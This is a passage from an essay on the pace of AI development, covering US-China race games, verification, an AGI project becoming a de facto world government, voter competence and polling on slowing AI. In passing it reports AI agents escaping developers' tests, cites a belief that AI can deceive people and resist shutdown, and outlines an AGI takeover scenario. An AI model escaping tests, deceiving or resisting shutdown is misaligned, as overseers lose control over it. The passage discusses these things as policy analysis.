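A government that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good faces a stag hunt if it believes the 15 per cent figure and a prisoner's dilemma if it believes the 1 per cent figure. So we can't tell which game the United States and China are playing without knowing what their leaders believe about the danger, and the two governments may disagree.

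Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but they concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of them, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition they model.

Their model also includes a case that the two simple games leave out. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind it fears catastrophe less and races in the hope of overtaking. Supporters of the race objection expect China to race in this way. Still, a large lead gives the leader some room to pause, and the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are almost level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither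 state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

### How much delay a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can slow down alone for a while without losing its lead. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for six months or go at half speed for a year before its rival catches up. Either way, it gives up six months of progress. Anthropic's six-week delay would require only a small lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would require an equally long lead or an agreement with China.

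Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September 2026 summit that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The gap in hardware may be wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese developers can narrow that gap by buying American chips or renting computing power abroad. The most advanced chip the US government allows them to buy is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best.

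Countries usually limit chip sales to win the AI race, but the limits could also help a country that wanted to slow down, because a longer lead would give it more time before rivals caught up. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures, so such controls may also make it harder for the two countries to slow down together.

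A lead can disappear faster than these calculations imply if a rival steals the leader's models. But it will last longer if the followers make much of their progress by copying the leader, because they will slow down when the leader does.

### What the two governments say they want

In public, the Chinese government sounds more willing to cooperate than the American one. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country". Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and said that the United States would not let anyone control or stifle AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

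These statements are weak evidence about what either government would do. A country that is behind has a reason to favour rules that restrain the leader, whether or not it would obey them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are hidden, so scholars must infer its aims from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

Countries' behaviour is harder to fake than their public statements. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar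 view, that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. But it also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Alibaba's plan also shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence.

If the race is mostly between American companies, Congress could end most of it with a domestic law, and the United States would lose much less by slowing down than Trump fears. But this could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. In the stag hunt, each government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow down. An American president who says that whoever wins AI wins gives Beijing a reason to think the United States is less likely to slow down, even if he says it only to impress voters at home.

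### Could each side check on the other?

Verification could make a slowdown possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country has a probability q of noticing early when the other starts to race, and responds by racing too. A country that starts racing gets 5 if its rival doesn't notice early and 2 if it does, for an average of 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. If q is more than one-third, this is less than the 4 that each country gets when both pace, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter them. But the warning must come early enough for the honest country to catch up, and during an intelligence explosion a delay of a few months might be too long.

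Large training runs are the easiest thing to check, because they need so many specialised chips. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI itself cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and counting chips would then be of little use. A limit on using AI to do AI research would be hard to verify even now, because outsiders can hardly see such research happening.

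Governments might also refuse to let inspectors in, because an inspector who sees enough of a laboratory to confirm that it is not racing could also learn how to copy its systems. Anthropic defended its redactions of METR's report on similar grounds. Chinese and American laboratories would have even more reason to worry about inspectors from each other's countries.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which participants simulated AI races between companies and states. It concludes that the best outcomes are most likely if the players recognise the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with rigorous verification. Real governments are harder to persuade than simulated ones, and the years needed to build trust would be a problem anyway if AI progresses as fast as Amodei thinks.

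### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. That requirement might be more useful than the channel, because a government cannot promise another government anything about its companies if it does not know what they are doing.

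On 10 November, Bessent said that he also expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). The chip rule followed six days later and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed there that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's news agency as reporting that Xi also urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

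None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI. The channel is for use after something goes wrong, and the military promise concerns how armed forces use AI. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither side gives up any of its lead by signing such agreements, so governments in a prisoner's dilemma would sign them as readily as governments in a stag hunt. A limit on training that one side accepted and the other could check would be much better evidence of a stag hunt.

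McGuire thinks the talks may still build confidence, though he suspects the September results were close to the most the relationship would allow. Under the payoffs above, a government should race unless it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down too, so going from 30 to 50 per cent sure would not change its decision.

### When one country decides for everyone

Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. If they voted to race for transformative AI and won the race, the other 96 per cent would live with the result. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as work in progress, explains how the winning country could end up governing the rest of the world.

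Whoever runs the first project to build AGI must decide what goals to give it and whose instructions it should follow. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project could soon be far ahead of everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. It would then be, in practice, a world government that nobody had chosen, and it would give the power back only if it wanted to. Forethought thinks this outcome is likely enough to plan for, but does not predict it. The outcome would require very fast, sustained progress concentrated in one place.

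Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its own government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. But a company that did reach it would be a dangerous ruler. Its AI might obey the chief executive alone, or the board and the largest shareholders, and companies have never had to design their internal rules for political power. If the government stepped in at the last moment, it would take control in a hurry and without allies.

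A project run by one government would have no authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain to get a share of control. Forethought prefers a project that several governments run together, since the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian. But such a coalition would also be stronger and harder for outsiders to restrain than a company or a single country.

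Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a project that represented everyone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Its argument about moral diversity is less convincing. Forethought thinks that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds much more diversity than going from a hundred million to all eight billion, because the first step multiplies the number by a hundred million and the second by only 80. By this way of counting, a world ruled by 10,000 people would already be halfway from a dictatorship to a democracy of a hundred million. Most of humanity would also be exposed to the coalition's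 mistakes without having a vote in it.

Countries in the coalition would have fixed votes of different weights, because one vote per country would give each citizen of a small state far more influence than each American, and one vote per person would reward whichever country could create digital citizens fastest. The arrangement would expire after some years so that members could design a better one once they knew more.

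The prospect of a world government makes losing the race look much worse, which may frighten rivals into stealing models, neglecting safety or attacking data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

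Forethought therefore recommends that countries outside the project receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. In the stag hunt, if these commitments raised the payoff for pacing while a rival raced from 0 to 1, pacing would be worth 3p + 1, and a government would need to be only more than half sure that its rival would pace, instead of more than two-thirds. But the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. Beijing and Washington would each want something firmer than the other's goodwill before relying on such a promise.

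## Whether the public would judge the risk well

If the United States and China found a reliable way to slow down together, voters could set the pace without handing the lead to a rival, but they might still set it badly. They could forbid AI that would have saved millions of lives because it frightened them, or allow a system that nobody can switch off because they weren't paying attention. Some people conclude that experts, or the companies that know the technology best, should decide instead.

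### Why voters may know too little

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of American adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 34 per cent correctly answered "large language model", the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 48 per cent were not sure. Among people who use AI every day, only 41 per cent knew. This is a weak test of understanding, since plenty of people who can't say what DNA stands for have sensible views on cloning. But a voter who doesn't know how companies train a model will struggle to judge which limits on training would be useful.

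Voters also have little selfish reason to learn. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. If electing the candidate with the better AI policy were worth 10,000 dollars to a voter, finding out which candidate that was would bring an expected gain of about a sixtieth of a cent. For someone who cares equally about all 340 million Americans, the expected gain would be more than 50,000 dollars if each American benefited as much, but few people seem to think about their vote this way.

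In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters have a worse problem than ignorance, because their mistakes lean the same way. Random guesses would cancel one another out and leave the informed minority to decide. He attributed the bias to the fact that holding a comforting false belief does an individual voter almost no harm. He compared how economists and the public answered a 1996 survey, and found the public more suspicious of foreign trade and of machines that replace workers. If he is right, voters might slow AI to protect jobs, when the danger is the better reason, and choose the wrong rules as a result.

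In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan thinks citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), he argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation under epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. But his principle seems to apply to anyone who makes dangerous decisions for other people, including a company whose AI agents have escaped from its own tests.

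People may also favour whatever already exists. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status quo bias in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement. It is unclear which way the bias would push a vote on AI, because voters attached to today's technology would want AI to stop improving, while those attached to today's policy would leave the companies alone. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for this bias in 2006. Under this test, someone who opposes both a faster and a slower pace should be able to explain why the present pace, which nobody chose on its merits, is about right.

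### Knowing best and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than others does not give someone the right to rule them. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with Caplan, he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He reasons that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, so it is unjustified to expect everyone to accept their rule for that reason.

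Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. If a panel of economists stops the majority from imposing a tariff, it mostly prevents the majority from bossing consumers. He would presumably say the same about a court that struck down a popular ban on chatbots. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* that a ruling majority bosses people as much as a panel would. He thinks bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best is not enough to make them so.

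Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps only if a person can identify a reliable expert more easily than she can work out the answer herself, and that in politics citizens often have reason to trust different experts. Eminent AI researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree sharply about the danger, and a voter who can't judge it herself probably can't tell which of them to believe.

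These replies defeat the claim that AI experts are entitled to rule, but they do much less to reassure someone who fears a bad result. A homeowner has the right to overrule an engineer about a load-bearing wall, but the roof may still collapse. Similarly, a person can agree that the companies have no right to set the pace of AI and still dread the pace voters would choose.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done. On his theory, a democratic decision binds people partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance. If voters did worse than chance on AI, that would seriously weaken his case for their authority.

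### When a majority does better than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large group can be far more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his assumptions. Voters choose between two options by majority. Each has the same probability p of being right, and they judge independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one-half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

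| Number of voters | Majority right if p is 52% | Majority right if p is 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 101 | 66% | 34% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If each of 1,001 voters has a chance p of 52 per cent of being right, about 520 will be right on average, and a majority takes 501. Luck typically moves the total by about 16 votes, so the majority is usually right. If p is 48 per cent, the majority is wrong 90 per cent of the time. When Caplan claims that voters' mistakes lean one way, he is in effect claiming that p is below one-half on some questions. Nobody can measure p for questions about superintelligence, because there are no known answers to check the voters' answers against.

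Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Suppose the 1,001 voters fall into 11 groups of 91, and everyone in a group copies one commentator who is right 52 per cent of the time. There are then only 11 independent judgements, and the majority is right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if all the voters judged independently.

Voters who think for themselves can still share the same evidence. Suppose that published safety tests are misleading one time in five. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the tests are sound and 40 per cent of the time when they mislead, or 56 per cent overall. The majority in a group of 1,001 will almost always be right when the tests are sound and almost always wrong when they mislead, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time. Adding millions more voters would not raise that figure. Better evidence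 would raise it, but the companies currently control much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, find a similar tension between independence and competence in most theorems of this kind. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but accept that larger groups are more reliable. In the example, 1,001 voters are right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for one voter.

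The theorem also requires that one option be objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. Voters can perhaps be right or wrong about whether a system would escape its developers' control, but it is much less clear that they can be right or wrong about how much danger is worth accepting for a cure.

### Does it help to think differently?

Landemore, who co-wrote the proposal for a worldwide assembly on AI, makes an argument that relies less on numbers. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that a group whose members think differently can outperform a group of the most able individuals. She drew on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which the best problem solvers tended to get stuck at the same points, while randomly chosen ones got stuck at different points and could help one another.

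Page also uses an exact formula for estimates, in which the square of the crowd's error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses, measured as the average squared distance from the crowd's average guess. Suppose that AI will reach some ability in 10 months and three people guess 2, 12 and 22. Their average squared error is about 71 and the spread is about 67, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The crowd's average guess of 12 is two months off, although two of the three people are off by 8 and 12 months.

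But the formula doesn't mean that every difference of opinion helps. If a fourth person guesses 62 months, the guesses are more spread out, but their average moves to 24.5 months, which is further from the right answer. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem did not justify the large claims people made for it. Their model also assumes that people agree on what makes an answer better and recognise a better one when they see it. People may be able to do this when comparing bus routes on a map, but nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence.

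Landemore's argument is therefore more convincing about spotting overlooked problems than about estimating the chance of extinction. A nurse or a prison officer may think of a misuse that would not occur to an engineer. The argument also assumes, as Rost notes, that everyone involved has broadly the same kind of mind, and nobody has shown that a diverse human group would keep its advantage over a machine that thinks quite differently.

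### The unilateralist's curse

Even if developers judge danger better than voters do, letting each developer act on its own judgement can produce worse decisions. In 1859 Thomas Austin released some European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so but had not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member's estimate of the action's value is likely to be too high.

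Suppose that five developers can each launch a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one launches. If a launch required three of the five to agree, the chance would be under 1 per cent. The table also covers the opposite mistake, in which each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good system dangerous.

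| Rule | Dangerous system launched | Good system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may launch | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the opposite problem to the curse. When every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. If a treaty required every government to approve an AI system, a single government could block a beneficial one, just as one permanent member can block a resolution of the UN Security Council.

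The calculation assumes that the developers are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would be wrong together, and the risk would be 10 per cent under every rule. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, a majority would wrongly launch about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent if any one developer could launch alone. Bostrom and colleagues' model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Real developers have investors and rivals, which gives them reasons to launch despite doubts.

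A developer can reduce the unilateralist's curse on its own by asking what it would believe if all the others had considered the same choice and declined. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation of the usual error above zero. That would be a demanding standard for a company racing its competitors.

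The curse is more an argument against separate decisions than for democracy. Bostrom and colleagues observe that even a rule letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action. In the table, a single regulator would reduce the 41 per cent to 10 per cent. They also suggest a majority vote among those able to act, but admit there may be reasons to include everyone affected. A vote among developers would favour optimists, because it would leave out people who had judged the technology too dangerous to build and never acquired the means. If each country held its own vote, the most optimistic country could still launch.

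The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if his colleagues would not. Society can also recover from most mavericks' mistakes, but it could not recover from an AI system that killed everyone.

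### How people change their minds after hearing experts

Most surveys record what people think before they have had much reason to think about AI. A deliberative poll is designed to estimate what they would think after considering it. Researchers survey a sample, then give some participants balanced information and let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, they survey everyone again, including a control group that did not take part in the discussions.

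*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes such a poll on how AI chatbots should behave. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more in the control groups. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country.

| Country | Participants | Before | After |
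|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

In Spain and the United States, participants' agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. But in every country, fewer participants ended up thinking that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. The views of people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved closer together. These changes look more like learning than panic, though they don't prove that participants' judgement improved.

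The sample was also less representative than its size suggests. Only about 9 per cent of the people the pollsters first interviewed took part, and weighting by age, gender and education cannot fully correct for any unusual interest in AI among them. Meta, which sells AI products, organised the forum with Stanford and chose the countries. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish deliberation that changes who agrees with whom from deliberation that moves everyone's views in parallel. The averages in the table are compatible with either, and a parallel shift could come from a persuasive argument or a slanted briefing.

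Later events dealt with newer systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in November 2025. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but were open to such uses with safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent completed an action. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to the same lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In Switzerland, a citizens' assembly of 40 people produced 20 proposals on AI after four days, according to EPFL, a technical university.

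People can weigh arguments with less effort than this. In a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, described in The Fulcrum, majorities found many arguments against AI rules convincing, such as that regulation would stifle innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments for the rules convincing. This could mean that the voters were open to both sides, or that they tended to agree with whichever argument they had just read.

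The Stanford polls concerned chatbots, agents and automated decisions, so they are indirect evidence about the pace of frontier AI. They do bear on Caplan's problem of incentives, because one person among a few hundred, with an expert to question, has much more reason to pay attention than one voter among 150 million. But the other voters remain as uninformed as before and might reject what the few hundred decide.

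### Facts and acceptable risk

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* proposes that experts say what is possible and the public says what is desirable. Much of a decision on pace divides this way. How likely a system is to escape control and how quickly safety research could reduce that risk are technical questions. How many lives faster development would have to save to justify a given chance of extinction is a question about values, on which machine-learning researchers have no special standing.

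A small calculation separates the two. Let p be the chance that a system is catastrophic, L the harm from launching it if it is, and B the loss from blocking it if it is safe. Blocking is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B/(B + L)

A voter who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as losing a safe system should block a launch when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. A voter who thinks it would be only four times as bad should block a launch when the chance is above 20 per cent. Two voters who both accept an expert's estimate of 10 per cent can therefore disagree about launching without either being wrong about the facts.

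The division breaks down when experts summarise their findings. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator who declares a model "safe" has made such a decision. The companies already make part of this value judgement when they set the embedded evaluators' risk thresholds. The public could take over that part if evaluators reported probabilities and left the threshold to a public body.

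Experts would still disagree about p, and Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern questions on which there is no robust expertise. The disagreement doesn't matter if the public sets the limit at 1 per cent and the experts' estimates run from 5 to 25 per cent, because every estimate then supports a halt. But if the limit is 10 per cent, some estimates support a halt and others don't. Voters may be no better than anyone else at telling which expert is right, but they can say whether they would rather risk halting unnecessarily or failing to halt when they should.

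## What people want and what elected governments have chosen

For three years, most Americans have told pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet the president whom Americans elected in 2024 refuses to slow AI down, and Congress has not passed a law that would. Judged by polls, the government is ignoring the public, but the public also elected the government that made this choice.

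### What people mean by "too fast"

Americans' views on the pace of AI have been fairly steady since 2023. That year, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to a poll for a think tank called the AI Policy Institute, described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent in early May. Pollsters use different methods and questions, so small differences between these figures mean little, but Americans were clearly cautious long before Amodei called for a slowdown.

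People who think AI is moving too fast may not want someone to slow it, so the wording of poll questions matters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it. In a poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, which is a view about adoption rather than the pace of development.

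Bostrom's timing model implies that young people should be the most willing to wait for transformative AI, but the polling evidence is mixed. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI development than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But YouGov found in the spring that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right, so age may explain very little of the difference in views.

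### When the question mentions China

Many pollsters make people choose between two goals, and the wording of each goal matters.

| Poll | Cautious option | Share | Fast option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | 77% | Advance rapidly despite errors | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
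| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Develop AI safely and responsibly | 73% | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 23% |

The first result comes from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and the second from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters. The wording of all three questions favours the cautious option, since few people want AI that is careless or irresponsible. The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows how much this wording matters, because the same people also answered the plainer question about slowing down. At least 18 per cent of them put safety ahead of winning but did not call a slowdown good.

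None of these questions covers whether the United States should slow down if China does not. The closest recent evidence is a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. US officials believe the United States is ahead, but many Americans doubt it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was.

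Fewer people care about winning the AI race than politicians seem to assume. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent of adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, from 26 per cent of those under 30 to 56 per cent of those 65 and over. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute put the argument that America should build superintelligence before China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. But the institute favours regulation, and people may have been less worried about China then. It is fair to say that Americans want a slower pace, but it is unclear whether they would still want one if it meant falling behind.

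### A closer look at the superintelligence poll

The most detailed survey on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which covers 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the answer and launched the Statement on Superintelligence that October. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which meant much the same as superintelligence. They read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, a claim that other researchers dispute.

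Sixty-four per cent were then "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. If researchers could confirm this, just over half of this opposition might disappear, and the Statement's separate demand for public buy-in might not be hard to meet.

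Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, so more than a third must have supported both. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A pause until AI is proven safe would amount to a complete stop if nobody ever proved it, but the two proposals get very different levels of support, so politicians on either side can cite a poll that favors their position.

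The survey also gives some evidence on whether the public is cautious out of ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But the test counted as correct the belief that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so it partly measured how dangerous people thought AI was. People who work in AI and machine learning were much more open to moving quickly, and 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was still the most popular approach in that group.

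A 2025 Pew study provides a better comparison of experts with the public. It found that 56 per cent of American AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Despite the experts' optimism, majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Attitudes differ more between countries than between American parties. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Its online sample in China overrepresents educated people in cities, which probably exaggerates the gap. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about a fifth of Indians. These questions were about hopes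 and fears rather than how fast AI should develop, but the answers suggest it is risky to assume that the rest of the world would vote as Americans would.

### A majority without a preferred decider

Americans agree far more about the pace of AI than about who should set it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In Bryson Gillette's poll, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide, followed by national regulators. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was handling it.

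*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes this as two crises of confidence, one in the technology and one in the institutions meant to govern it. The combination favours the status quo. Sixty per cent of a legislature might want to slow AI down, but they could still fail if a third of that majority would trust only the states with the power, a third only a federal agency, and the rest only scientists.

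### What the federal government and the states have done

Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The same article describes an October 2026 poll in which 33 per cent of Americans and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he described as a constitution for the companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could make companies more careful, but none of them limits how fast a company may train its next model. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would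 not be illegal.

States have passed binding laws, but these do not limit the pace of AI development either. California's 2025 law, written by state senator Scott Wiener, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law by Alex Bores, then a state assembly member. Colorado passed a broader law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, but has since repealed and replaced it. An earlier bill of Wiener's came closer to public control because it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California's elected legislature passed that bill in 2024, but its elected governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

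The federal government has tried to override even these modest laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes a second bill, introduced that September, that would temporarily ban such regulation. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. There is a case for a single national rule, since a company can hardly train one model to fifty different standards. But a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them would leave the decision with the companies.

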